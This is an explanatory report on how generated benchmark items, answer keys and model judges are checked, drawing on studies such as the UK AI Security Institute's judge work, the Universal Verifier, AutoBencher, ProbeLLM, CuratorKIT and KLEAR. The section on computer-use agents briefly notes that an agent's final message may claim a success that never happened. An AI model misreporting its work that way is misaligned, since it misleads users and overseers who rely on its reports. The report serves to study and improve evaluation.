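Across eight question-answering datasets and ten models, this method performed about as well as methods that need several responses. The models were small open ones and members of OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models. The method also needs the probability the model assigns to each token, and not every provider reveals these probabilities.

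Villani and colleagues prove that both kinds of error become exponentially rarer as responses get longer. The proof assumes that hallucinated text has higher average and peak entropy than accurate text. A falsehood that a model states as confidently as a fact does not meet this condition, so no response is long enough to expose it. Most answer keys are also only a few words long, which leaves little text to measure.

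The method can work without labelled examples if hallucinations are rare, because a few of them barely distort the reference values. If a share γ of the responses in the reference set are hallucinated, the set's cumulative distribution can be wrong by up to γ, plus sampling error. In the running example γ is 0.2, so the distribution for a reference set built from unchecked keys could be off by up to 20 percentage points, plus sampling error.

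### Model judges

A model judge receives a question and a response, often with grading instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. It can grade open-ended responses that no program could compare with an answer key. But a favorable result shows only that a particular model, given a particular prompt, rated the response satisfactory.

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, before February 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses model judges. The Institute's questions call for answers of 100 to 400 words, and experts write grading guidance for each question. The judge reads the question, the guidance and the response, reasons step by step, and grades the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not answered. The prompt describes every response as written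 by a scientist, so it doesn't reveal which model wrote it.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen measure the judge's agreement with human experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unlike plain accuracy, alpha can count confusing "correct" with "partially correct" as a smaller mistake than confusing "correct" with "incorrect". The Institute typically found values of 0.75 to 0.90 on its finished evaluations, so the judge and the experts disagreed 10–25% as much as they would have by chance.

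Better prompts improved the judge most, particularly worked examples and instructions to reason before grading. Taking the most common of five grades helped less, and using more than ten grades added little. A judge that agreed well with experts on one model's responses did not necessarily agree well with them on another's. The Institute therefore usually had experts grade 50 responses per evaluation from each new system that was much stronger than earlier ones or came from an unfamiliar family. A sample of 50 is enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to measure a minor one. If the judge and expert disagreed on 5 of the 50, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 3% to 22%.

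### What a reference answer changes

Guidance like the Institute's allows a judge to grade a response without knowing the subject. The models that Davidson and colleagues tested had to judge share prices from memory. With the true price in the prompt, they would only have had to compare two numbers. Ren and colleagues found that even this can go wrong. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen do not report how their judge performs without guidance, so their results do not show how much the guidance contributes to its agreement with experts.

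Grading can also be unfair when the guidance asks for more than the question does. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that if a question asks only for the name of the British prime minister but the guidance adds the date of the election, a judge may give only partial credit to a response with the right name. Guidance that requires two examples is unfair unless the question asks for two. The Institute usually has people or AI systems answer its draft questions in two or three rounds, and treats difficulty in grading the answers as a sign that the guidance needs work.

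A judge that grades against a reference answer depends on that answer being correct. The Institute's prompt tells the judge not to use information outside the guidance. If the guidance wrongly names Murakami, a judge that follows the prompt will reject the correct answer, "Fosse", even if it would otherwise have accepted it. This works well for grading responses against a trusted key, but it cannot check the 1,000 generated keys, because there are no trusted answers to compare them with.

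### Biases in the verdicts

Judges may favour longer responses, the first of two responses shown, or responses from their own model family. Designers can test for order bias by showing the judge the same pair in both orders. To test whether judges favour their own family, the Institute compares the share of each system's responses that the judge marks correct with the share that human experts mark correct. By this measure, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no sign that judges favoured their own output.

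Lu and colleagues, by contrast, did find such favouritism among strong models. The Institute's guidance may explain the difference, because it leaves less room for the judge's own opinion. The Institute's measure could also miss some bias, because the share marked correct stays the same if a judge wrongly accepts ten of a model's responses and wrongly rejects ten others.

A tendency to accept too much is often easier to measure than favouritism. It has been severe among judges of computer-use agents, models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in a browser or other software.

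### Checking computer-use agents

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a particular face wash. The record of its work may run to hundreds of screenshots, and the proof that it bought the wrong size may appear in only one of them. The agent's final message may also claim a success that never happened. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the Universal Verifier, a judge that they built for such records. It works in several steps:

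1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before seeing what the agent did.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones.
3. It scores each criterion against the selected screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's own claims.
4. It looks separately for harmful side effects, such as buying a warranty that the user did not request.
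5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and identifies where any failure occurred.

The first step addresses two biases. A judge that writes its criteria while looking at the agent's work tends to tailor them to what the agent did. Judges also add requirements that aren't in the task, which penalizes agents that did everything the user asked. About half of the improvement during development came from better criteria.

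The verifier scores the quality of the agent's work separately from whether the user got the intended result. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password can earn full marks for its work even though the task failed.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, at judging whether the task succeeded. In the table, human labels count as the truth. The company's own experts labelled the first dataset (140 records), and annotators from the firm Browserbase labelled the second (106 records). Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

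| Judge and model | First dataset: false acceptance | False rejection | κ | Second dataset: false acceptance | False rejection | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
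| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

Giving the older judges a stronger model made them stricter, but they also rejected more successful tasks. The Universal Verifier uses the same model and agrees with people much better, so its design accounts for much of the gain. It still rejects nearly a third of the tasks people considered successful.

An earlier validation of WebVoyager's judge on 300 tasks reported a κ of 0.70. That test used a different model and different tasks, but the drop to 0.31 and 0.13 shows that a judge's agreement on one test may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

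On the second dataset, two human annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.53–0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude from a κ of 0.58 between the verifier and people that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But with annotators who had not yet seen the verifier's verdict, the κ was only 0.39, which is below the agreement between humans. It rose to 0.63 after they saw the verdict.

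The annotators changed about 17% of their judgements when they saw the verifier's verdict, nearly all from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to failures that the annotators had missed. That is plausible, since one wrong screenshot among hundreds is easy to overlook, but some annotators may have deferred to the verifier. A third group of experts could have shown which explanation was right by reviewing the disputed records without seeing any verdict.

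Published scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. On the WebVoyager benchmark, GPT-5 completed 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. The true figure may lie between the two, because the benchmark's judge accepts many failures and the Universal Verifier rejects many successes.

Rosset and colleagues also asked an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to design the verifier's prompts. Starting from scratch, the agent reached about 70% of the human expert's quality in 5% of the time, but most of its changes were small and it missed some of the most important ideas. It improved on the expert's best version when given that as a starting point. Both efforts relied on human labels to tell which changes helped.

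### The five kinds compared

The error figures in this table come from different tasks, so they do not rank the five kinds of verifier.

| Verifier | What acceptance certifies | Measured error | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | No overall rate; Lean has had a soundness bug, and the share of mistranslated statements in OpenAI's release is unknown | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
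| Test suite | The program gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs | Accepts 19% of incorrect human programs with random inputs and 9% with SAGA (Ma and colleagues) | A bug appears only on untested inputs |
| Fact-checker | The evidence supports the extracted claims | Accepts 22% of faulty responses and rejects 9% of sound ones (Gong and Chen) | The evidence is wrong or out of date, or the checker misses a claim |
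| Consistency check | The model gives the same answer repeatedly, or shows little uncertainty | One-response methods do about as well as repeated sampling (Villani and colleagues) | The model consistently repeats a false belief |
| Model judge | The judge finds that the response meets its instructions | Alpha of 0.75–0.90 with experts (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen); accepts 1–8% of failed computer tasks and rejects 31–32% of successful ones (Rosset and colleagues) | The reference answer is false, or the judge trusts an unsupported claim |

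## Reducing hallucination while a dataset is being written

A verifier leaves fewer errors behind if it receives fewer to begin with, so designers also try to prevent false keys while the generator is writing. Suppose a generator has to write a question and an answer key about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. From memory, it may write "Murakami". The designer can add several safeguards:

1. Supply a source. The generator receives an article about the prize and writes the question and key from it.
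2. Withhold the source from the tested model, so that the question tests knowledge and not reading.
3. Compute the answer with a tool. If the question asks how old the winner was, a program can subtract one date from the other.
4. Let the generator abstain. If the article does not name the other candidates, the generator should return no question about them.
5. Have a different model compare the key with the article.
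6. Discard items that the judge scores below a threshold.

Most published systems combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Writing from a source

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom et al., 2025) uses the first three safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo proposes a topic, receives the relevant Wikipedia articles, and writes questions that a model could answer without them. For mathematics, it writes a Python program along with each question, and the program's output becomes the answer key. The tested models can't run code or see the articles.

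The system also searches for topics that models do badly on. In each of eight rounds, it proposes five topics, writes 50 questions on each and tests a model on them. It then uses the model's accuracy on each topic to guide the next round of proposals. A run costs about $15.

Li and colleagues had people check the keys. The table compares the share judged wrong with the share of questions that the best tested model missed. (The paper's text swaps the history and science error rates.)

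| Subject | Keys judged wrong | Questions the best model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 51.4% |
| Economics | 3.3% | 32.1% |
| Science | 6.7% | 47.5% |
| History | 7.2% | 44.0% |

A topic with many false answer keys looks difficult, so a search for difficult topics could select for errors. The measured error rates are too low for this to explain most of the difficulty. Even if the best model lost a point for every false key in the history questions, that would account for only about 7 of the 44 points.

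However, the check was fairly narrow. For the three factual subjects, crowdworkers saw a question, its key and a paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had picked from the article, and judged whether the key was correct according to the paragraph. They saw the full article only if the paragraph did not contain the answer. This catches keys that the source does not support, but it can miss a key that copies a true sentence but does not answer the question.

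One of the randomly drawn questions printed in the paper is an example of this. The question is what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, during the Permian-Triassic extinction, and the answer key is that they "suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event". A tested model that describes their fate during the extinction itself would probably lose the point. The other science question printed with it asks for a carbon ratio "below normal" and barely makes sense. Two examples are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that more than 6.7% of the science questions may have been defective.

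Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without Wikipedia. The best model answered all of them correctly, and the median model got 95% right. The experiment did not measure how many answer keys were false, so it does not show that using Wikipedia reduced errors. The high scores suggest that most answer keys written from memory were right, because the generator had kept to facts that other models also knew. Wikipedia probably helped by letting the generator ask about less familiar facts without making many more errors.

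### When people write on the same topics

A main finding of AutoBencher was that Gemini Pro, then a strong model, did unexpectedly badly on some topics, such as Fordism and the Permian extinction. To check whether the question generator had caused this, Li and colleagues gave crowdworkers the same topics and access to Wikipedia, and asked them to write questions. The table gives Gemini Pro's rank among 17 models.

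| Subject | Average rank on existing tests | Rank on generated questions | Rank on human-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| History | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Science | 7 | 14 | 5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses do not depend on who writes the questions. Gemini Pro's ranks support this conclusion in economics but not in history or science. The human-written questions were also easier, with the best model missing 13–27% of them. The generated questions may have covered more obscure details, or more of them may have had faults that the crowdworkers did not check for.

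There was less evidence that the generator favoured models from its own family. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-4 Turbo on questions that GPT-4 Turbo had written, and the GPT and Claude models kept the same relative order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions.

AutoBencher's safety test avoids false keys by using only requests that are meant to be harmful. The correct response is always to refuse, so the generator never has to write a key, and any error must be in the request. Human raters considered 98.4% of the requests harmful. On the rest, the test would penalize a model for answering a harmless question.

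### Tools and a search for failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much newer generator, GPT-5.2, which can search the web and run Python to write each question and verify its answer key. ProbeLLM searches for questions that a particular target model gets wrong. At each step it either tries a new topic or varies an earlier question, and it searches more often in areas where it has already found failures. It uses only questions with definite answers because these are easier to grade.

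In a human audit, ProbeLLM's items scored 93.6% for answerability, 96.4% for lack of ambiguity and 93.6% for correctness. The implied error rate of 6.4% is close to AutoBencher's for history and science, although ProbeLLM's generator is two years newer. The two audits used different questions and procedures, so the similar rates are not evidence that generators have stopped improving. ProbeLLM's search for model failures may also collect items with wrong answer keys, since a wrong key usually makes the target model appear to fail.

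The same rate of false answer keys distorts a strong model's results more than a weak model's. Suppose that 6.4% of keys are false for every target model and that each false key counts as a failure. On questions that ProbeLLM developed from MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B failed 86% of the time, so the generator's false keys would account for about 7% of its recorded failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed only 36% of the time, so they would account for about 18% of its recorded failures.

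Huang and colleagues report that questions made with web search or Python exposed more failures than questions made by rewording existing ones. That comparison does not show whether tools made the answer keys more accurate, because a faulty program or a misread web page would also produce apparent failures. GPT-5.2 both wrote the answer key and graded the target's answers against it.

### Permission to write fewer questions

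ProbeLLM drops a question if the generator's Python code still fails after three retries. This is a simple form of abstention, but it depends on an error the computer can detect. Uncertainty about a date triggers no such error, so the generator may still supply a date.

Many generation prompts also demand a fixed number of questions. For example, the method proposed in the 2024 audit of Anthropic's model-written questions asks for 40 at a time. If a source contains only two clear facts, a request for three questions encourages the generator to invent a third fact or ask about something trivial.

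If the generator in the running example withheld its 300 lowest-confidence keys, and 120 of these were false, the other 700 would include 80 false keys. The share of false keys would fall from 20% to about 11%. This share falls only if the low-confidence keys are false more often than the rest. None of the systems discussed here measures whether they are, but a designer could do so by removing the quota and having people check the withheld keys.

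### Checking a key against its own source

If the generator writes from a source, the pipeline can save the passage with the item and give both to a judge. CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), works this way. The judge lists the supported and unsupported claims in an answer and scores the answer's grounding from 0 to 1. The library rejects items that score below 0.7 by default and records the reason. Saving the passage avoids a second search, which might return a similar passage that lacks the relevant sentence.

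CuratorKIT produces training data, where a few bad examples may do little harm. A test needs stricter checks because every incorrect reference answer affects a score.

In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested the grounding check on 3,507 examples from FaithDial, a dataset of conversations labelled for whether each response is faithful to its source. The table gives the results for their largest judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The checklist method breaks the judgement into smaller questions.

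| Method | Faithful responses accepted | Accepted responses that were faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Exact passage | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Passage found by a new search | 61.5% | 56.6% |
| Exact passage, with a checklist | 65.1% | 69.5% |
| General quality score, no passage | 14.0% | 27.2% |

Giving the judge the exact passage worked only slightly better than a new search, and with the smallest judge the search worked slightly better. The checklist made a larger difference. A general quality score was nearly useless for finding faithful responses.

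When the grounding check was given the exact passage, 41% of the responses it accepted were still unfaithful. That share would be lower for most generated tests, because this dataset contains so many unfaithful responses. Another judge in the study accepted 98% of the faithful responses, but only 29% of the responses it accepted were faithful, so at most about 30% of the whole dataset is faithful. The grounding check therefore accepts at most about 19% of unfaithful responses.

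If these rates held for the running example, the check would keep about 514 true keys and up to 38 false ones. The share of false keys would fall from 20% to about 7%, but the check would also discard 286 good questions. Conversational responses differ from short answer keys, so the real figures could be quite different.

In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had generators produce answers with deliberate faults. With their largest generator and smallest judge, the pipeline's checks caught 89% of answers that contradicted the source and 77% of those that relied on the model's memory instead of the source, but only 42% of items with a poor or ambiguous question. A check that compares an answer with a passage is unlikely to find a problem like the one in the ammonoid question.

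### Repairing rejected items

CuratorKIT tries to repair rejected items. It may rewrite the answer with less randomness, tell the generator to use only the passage, or write a new question. The same judge then evaluates the repaired item. With the largest generator, repairs raised the number of accepted items from 4,649 to 7,114.

It is unclear how many of the repaired items were correct. About 20% of the original items had a planted fault, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the pipeline caught 89% of these, or about 18% of all items. But it rejected only 11.5% of all items in the end, so it must have repaired and then accepted over a third of the faulty items it caught. Some repairs will have removed the fault, but others may have produced a faulty version that the judge missed, which can happen whenever a designer retries until something passes.

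The library's documentation recommends using a separate, stronger model as the judge, because models tend to be lenient towards their own output. The companion study used only Qwen models as generators and judges, so it does not test whether a judge from another family would do better.

### Better prompts and a minimum score

In 2024, the auditors of Anthropic's model-written questions proposed their own method for generating questions. They used the best models then available, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and wrote ten good example questions for each category. Each request included five of these examples, with explanations of what each one tested, and asked for 40 new questions at once. This helps the generator avoid duplicates because its earlier questions in the batch are still in its context. For variety, they added one of 15 extra instructions, such as to set the question in a historical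 period.

The auditors then had GPT-4o-mini, the model judge from their audit, rate each new question, and they discarded those that scored below 7 out of 10. They chose this threshold because keeping only questions with perfect scores would have made the dataset narrower and more expensive to produce.

The measured improvement in quality is small. The judge gave both Anthropic's original model-written questions and the new ones an average of 8.1. The new questions' average rose to 8.5 only when the auditors discarded the low-scoring ones, which would raise the average of any set.

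There is also reason to doubt the judge's ratings, which the auditors had only spot-checked. Under the rubric, a question whose answers have the wrong labels scores 3, and in two of the 16 original categories every label was reversed. If the auditors rated the questions without first correcting the labels, those two categories should have averaged about 3. With categories of equal size, the other 14 would then need to average 8.8 to bring the overall figure to 8.1. Either the auditors corrected the labels first or the judge probably missed many of the errors.

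The other measurements were mixed. One measure of variety rose by 2.9% on average and the other fell by 1%, which the auditors thought might be noise. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to answer each question in the most and least worrying way it could. If it could not produce both answers, the question was probably unclear or mislabelled. The new questions did better on this test in most categories, but worse in some.

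The auditors did not use the prompts that steered the generator towards human-chosen topics when making their final datasets, because they wanted a broader range of topics. The narrower gap between models' responses to human-written and generated questions may therefore not carry over to those datasets.

### What filtering removes

A filter can discard good questions as well as bad ones, and may not do so at random. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced their smallest judge with their largest, the share of items that passed both the grounding check and a general quality check fell from about 58% to 33–42%. Most of the extra rejections came from the quality check, which does not use the source. On FaithDial, the same kind of quality check had rejected 86% of faithful responses. A stronger judge can therefore make a dataset much smaller without making its answer keys much more accurate.

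A filter can also distort a test if the judge has to answer from memory. Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 questions, 800 with true keys and 200 with false ones, and keeps a question only if the judge's own answer matches the key. If the judge answers 90% of the first group correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the generator on 30% of the second, the filter keeps 720 + 60 = 780 questions. The share of false keys falls from 20% to about 8%, but the test also loses the 80 questions with true keys that the judge couldn't answer correctly.

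The judge would score 100% on this test, because the filter removed every question on which it disagreed with the key, while a perfect model would score 92%. Models that share the judge's knowledge and errors would also benefit. The 80 questions with correct keys that the filter removed are the ones that could have shown that another model knew more than the judge.

Selecting for difficulty has the opposite effect. If the designer keeps only the questions that the same model gets wrong, the test will contain 80 questions with true keys and 140 with false ones, so nearly two thirds of the keys will be false. ProbeLLM and AutoBencher select less strictly, and their audits found far fewer errors, but the example shows why a search for hard questions needs an especially accurate check on the keys.

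Giving the judge the source avoids part of this problem, because the judge can then approve an answer key that it could not have produced without the source. It may still reject passages that are difficult for it. The auditors saw a similar limit in their own test, where a weaker model could fail to produce both answers because the concept was too difficult for it, even if the question was sound.

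The studies described here report how many items their filters removed, but not whether those items were harder than the ones kept or covered different subjects. Both CuratorKIT and the auditors save their rejected questions, so checking this would take little extra work. A designer could run several models from different families on the accepted and rejected items whose keys are known to be correct. If the models do much worse on the rejected items, the filter has made the test easier. If the judge's own family does worst on them, the filter has also biased the ranking towards that family.

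## Human verification of generated items

Checking whether a filter has discarded good questions or kept bad ones requires correct verdicts on at least some items. For most factual questions, people have to provide those verdicts. But people also accept wrong answers and reject right ones, so knowing that people checked a dataset is of little use without also knowing which items they saw, what they looked for and what they knew about the subject.

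In the running example, a fairly good verifier accepted 780 questions. Twenty of them have false answer keys, but the designer does not know this.

### Full reviews, random samples and flagged items

| Design | Effect on the dataset | What the designer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| People review every item | Removes every error they notice | The remaining errors are ones the reviewers missed |
| People review a random sample | Removes only the errors in the sample | An estimate of the error rate for the whole set |
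| People review only flagged items | Removes many errors for little work | How many flagged items were bad, but nothing about the rest |

Even a full review rarely removes every error. If 20 items have wrong answer keys and reviewers notice 80% of them, 4 will remain. Reviewers who see one item at a time also miss problems with the set as a whole. For example, the crowdworkers who approved Anthropic's model-written questions couldn't see how many were duplicates.

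A random sample of 100 questions would contain two or three false answer keys on average, so removing them would leave about 17 in the dataset. The sample is therefore useful mainly for estimating how common false keys are.

Reviewing flagged items is better for removing errors than for estimating how common they are. Suppose a program flags 50 of 780 questions as suspicious, and false answer keys turn up in 12 of those 50 and 8 of the other 730. Reviewers who catch all 12 remove more than half of the errors by reading 6% of the questions. But the error rate is 24% among the flagged questions and about 1% among the rest, so reviewing only the flagged questions gives no idea of the rate among the others. To estimate that rate, the designer would also need to review a random sample of the unflagged questions.

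### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of a large dataset's items are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A designer who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen items can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of items checked. At that rate, a set of 10,000 items could still contain up to about 100 errors.

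In a small dataset, each sound item drawn slightly raises the chance that the next one is bad. The chance that 100 questions drawn from the 780 include none of the 20 false keys is

(760/780) × (759/779) × … × (661/681) ≈ 6.2%.

| Random sample | Upper limit on the error rate if no errors appear | Chance of missing all 20 false keys among 780 | False keys in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
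| 50 | 5.8% | 26% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.2% | 2.6 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 5.1 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.005% | 7.7 |

If 3 of 100 sampled items are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only half, a sample of 300 with no reported errors puts an upper limit of about 2% on the true error rate, not 1%. More generally, the limit is about 3/(n × s), where n is the sample size and s is the share of errors that reviewers notice. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't increase the share of errors that reviewers notice.

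### KLEAR: reviewing everything that is published

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 287 multiple-choice questions in Korean, all reviewed by people. It is meant to separate a model's knowledge from its ability to apply that knowledge. For each question, GPT-5.5 lists the rules and facts behind an existing exam question, then writes a new question that applies the same knowledge to a more complicated case.

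GPT-5.5 also checks each candidate question against 11 criteria, including whether the answer key is correct and whether only one option is right. A much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then tries to answer the question, and the candidate fails if GPT-5-nano answers correctly. Candidates that fail either check are revised once and tested again.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Candidates generated | 1,964 |
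| Pass the automated checks at the first attempt | 294 |
| Pass after a revision | 329 |
| Go to human reviewers | 301 |
| Pass human review at the first attempt | 252 |
| Pass after a further revision | 35 |
| Final test | 287 |

Most rejections came from the automated checks. Reviewers never saw 322 of the 623 candidates that passed these checks, partly because of a cap on similar questions and partly because time and money ran short. Kim and colleagues left the unreviewed candidates out of the test, so they do not have to assume that unreviewed candidates are as good as reviewed ones.

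Professional data annotators who were native Korean speakers reviewed the questions in two stages. They first saw only the question, the options and the key, and judged whether the Korean read naturally, whether the case was realistic, and whether a test-taker could spot the answer from its length, grammar or format. They saw GPT-5.5's list of rules and facts only after recording these judgements. They then judged whether the list and the case were enough to support the key, and whether the question required the intended kind of reasoning. A question passed only if every reviewer gave it the top rating on every criterion.

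The reviewers found defects in 49 of the 301 questions (16%), although all of them had passed the automated audit. Unnatural Korean was the most common problem. After GPT-5.5 revised the 49 questions using the reviewers' comments, 14 failed again, 8 of them on a criterion they had met before the revision. A designer should therefore have people recheck revised items.

The protocol is weaker at checking whether the answer keys are true. In the first stage, Kim and colleagues told reviewers not to check the answer against their own knowledge. In the second, reviewers compared it with a model-written list. If the list contained a false rule and the key followed from that rule, the question could pass both stages. The exam question's official answer gives some protection, because the list has to be consistent with it, but the new question may depend on a different rule on the list.

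Like any selection for difficulty, GPT-5-nano's check could have raised the proportion of items with false keys. It kept only 294 of the 627 candidates that passed the audit on the first attempt, which could have roughly doubled the proportion with false keys that the audit had missed.

A subject expert could use the test results for a further check that takes little work. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the keyed answer on about 264 of the 287 questions, so the expert could start with the other 23 or so. GPT-6.1 Sol and the generator have the same developer and may share some errors, so it would be worth adding the questions where Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer differed from the key.

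### Two weaker checks of generated sets

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AutoCodeBench, a set of 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages. They had a DeepSeek model write a solution and test inputs, ran the solution to get the expected outputs, and then had the model write a problem to match. Another DeepSeek model discarded problems whose tests did not fit the description.

Six professional annotators then judged problems in six of the languages and found 87.6% of them valid. The figure ranged from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell. The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that omits the name of a function the test calls. OpenAI's engineers found the same fault in SWE-bench Verified.

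If the rate held for the whole set, about 490 problems would be faulty. But only 1,133 of the 3,920 problems are in the six languages, and for the other 14 languages a model translated existing problems, which may introduce different errors. Chou and colleagues also don't report how many problems the annotators judged or how those problems were chosen, so a margin of error can't be calculated for the 87.6%.

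Annotators were also instructed to assume that the problem description was correct and to judge whether the tests agreed with it. They were allowed to approve tests that missed some special cases, so the 87.6% is weak evidence of how often an incorrect program would pass.

BioMol-MQA, a set of 1,683 questions about how drugs interact, had a weaker check. Sengupta, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of 100 questions. A co-author, who was a PhD student in bioinformatics, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored them from 0 to 2 on four criteria. On whether the answer followed from the supplied data, the student's scores averaged 1.79 and the model's averaged 1.91.

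Random selection is a strength, but an average rating doesn't show how many keys were wrong. If 2 is the best score, the student deducted 21 points in total, so between 11 and 21 of the 100 questions fell short on this criterion. Their faults could range from a slightly unclear link to the data to a false key. Sengupta and colleagues also take the similar averages as a sign that the student and the model broadly agreed, but two raters can have similar averages and still disagree about individual questions.

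A second reviewer from outside the team would have helped, but checking the answers against the supplied data cannot show whether that data is correct. About 700 of the questions concern molecular interactions that GPT-4o proposed from the drugs' chemical formulas. An answer key can follow correctly from a proposed interaction that does not occur. To check whether the interactions occur, a reviewer would need chemical evidence that the dataset does not contain.

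### Finding suspect items from models' answers

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) presents a method for choosing which questions experts should review when they can't review them all. The method uses the record of which models answered which questions correctly to find questions on which strong models do worse than weak ones.

When a question's answer key is wrong, strong models may give the true answer while some weaker ones give the key's wrong answer. Models with higher total scores will then tend to do worse on that question.

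The mathematics starts from the common practice of summarizing a model by its total score. If that score contains everything the results reveal about a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every question, so across many models, the results on any two questions should be positively correlated, or at least not negatively. Truong and colleagues calculate each question's average correlation with the others, using a type of correlation designed for right-or-wrong results, and send the 50 questions with the lowest averages to experts. They also test two related measures, including the correlation between each question and the total score.

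The experts looked for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. In one arithmetic question with a correct answer of 7 dollars, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Reading the question and answer key would not have revealed this fault, because it appears only when the program grades a model's response.

The method was applied to nine benchmarks, and at best the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions, a precision of 84%. For comparison, an earlier review of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so a random sample of 50 would include only four or five invalid ones. The method also led the expert to 16 faulty GSM8K questions that the earlier review had missed.

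Many errors can remain even when precision is high. Truong and colleagues report that each of their measures missed some invalid GSM8K questions and that the measures flagged different ones. The method should also have trouble detecting errors that strong models share, because the wrong answer key can then produce a positive correlation. It can also flag sound questions that test a specialized skill that models with high total scores lack.

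The method also requires testing many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, including large ones, from at least ten organisations. Running them all on a newly generated dataset costs money, but for a large dataset it costs less than having experts read every question.

They also tried having OpenAI's o1 model review questions before the experts did. It received each question, its answer key and several models' answers, and had to name the fault and give a short reason. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, it identified invalid questions with 98% precision. About 30 of the 100 were invalid, but only about one of those had a wrong key. Nearly all the others had grading faults, like the rejected "$7.00". The experiment supports using a model to find grading faults, but provides little evidence about whether a model can find wrong keys.

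### When reviewers defer to the model

A reviewer who sees a model's answer may accept it too easily. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports against the tables in those reports. The figures are objective facts, so the results are more relevant to answer keys than studies of opinions would be.

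Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This made them less likely to make corrections and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was a person's attitude towards AI, measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions.

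KLEAR's review had a similar imbalance, because reviewers had to explain any rating below the top one but could approve a question without explanation. A designer could remove the imbalance by having reviewers cite a source for every verdict, or by letting them reject an item with one click and leaving the repair to someone else. Beck and colleagues did not test these remedies.

AutoCodeBench's annotators saw a DeepSeek model's verdict and reasoning before giving their own. The same model had already filtered out the problems it rated faulty, so its comments on the rest were presumably mostly favourable. If the annotators deferred to it, the true share of valid problems is below the reported 87.6%.

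Showing annotators a model's suggestions may not save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, suggestions from a language model did not speed up the work, but they made annotators more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. Using these annotations to score the model inflated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The tasks were subjective, so the effect on factual answer keys is probably smaller, but an evaluation has the same problem if the model being tested helped people approve the answer keys.

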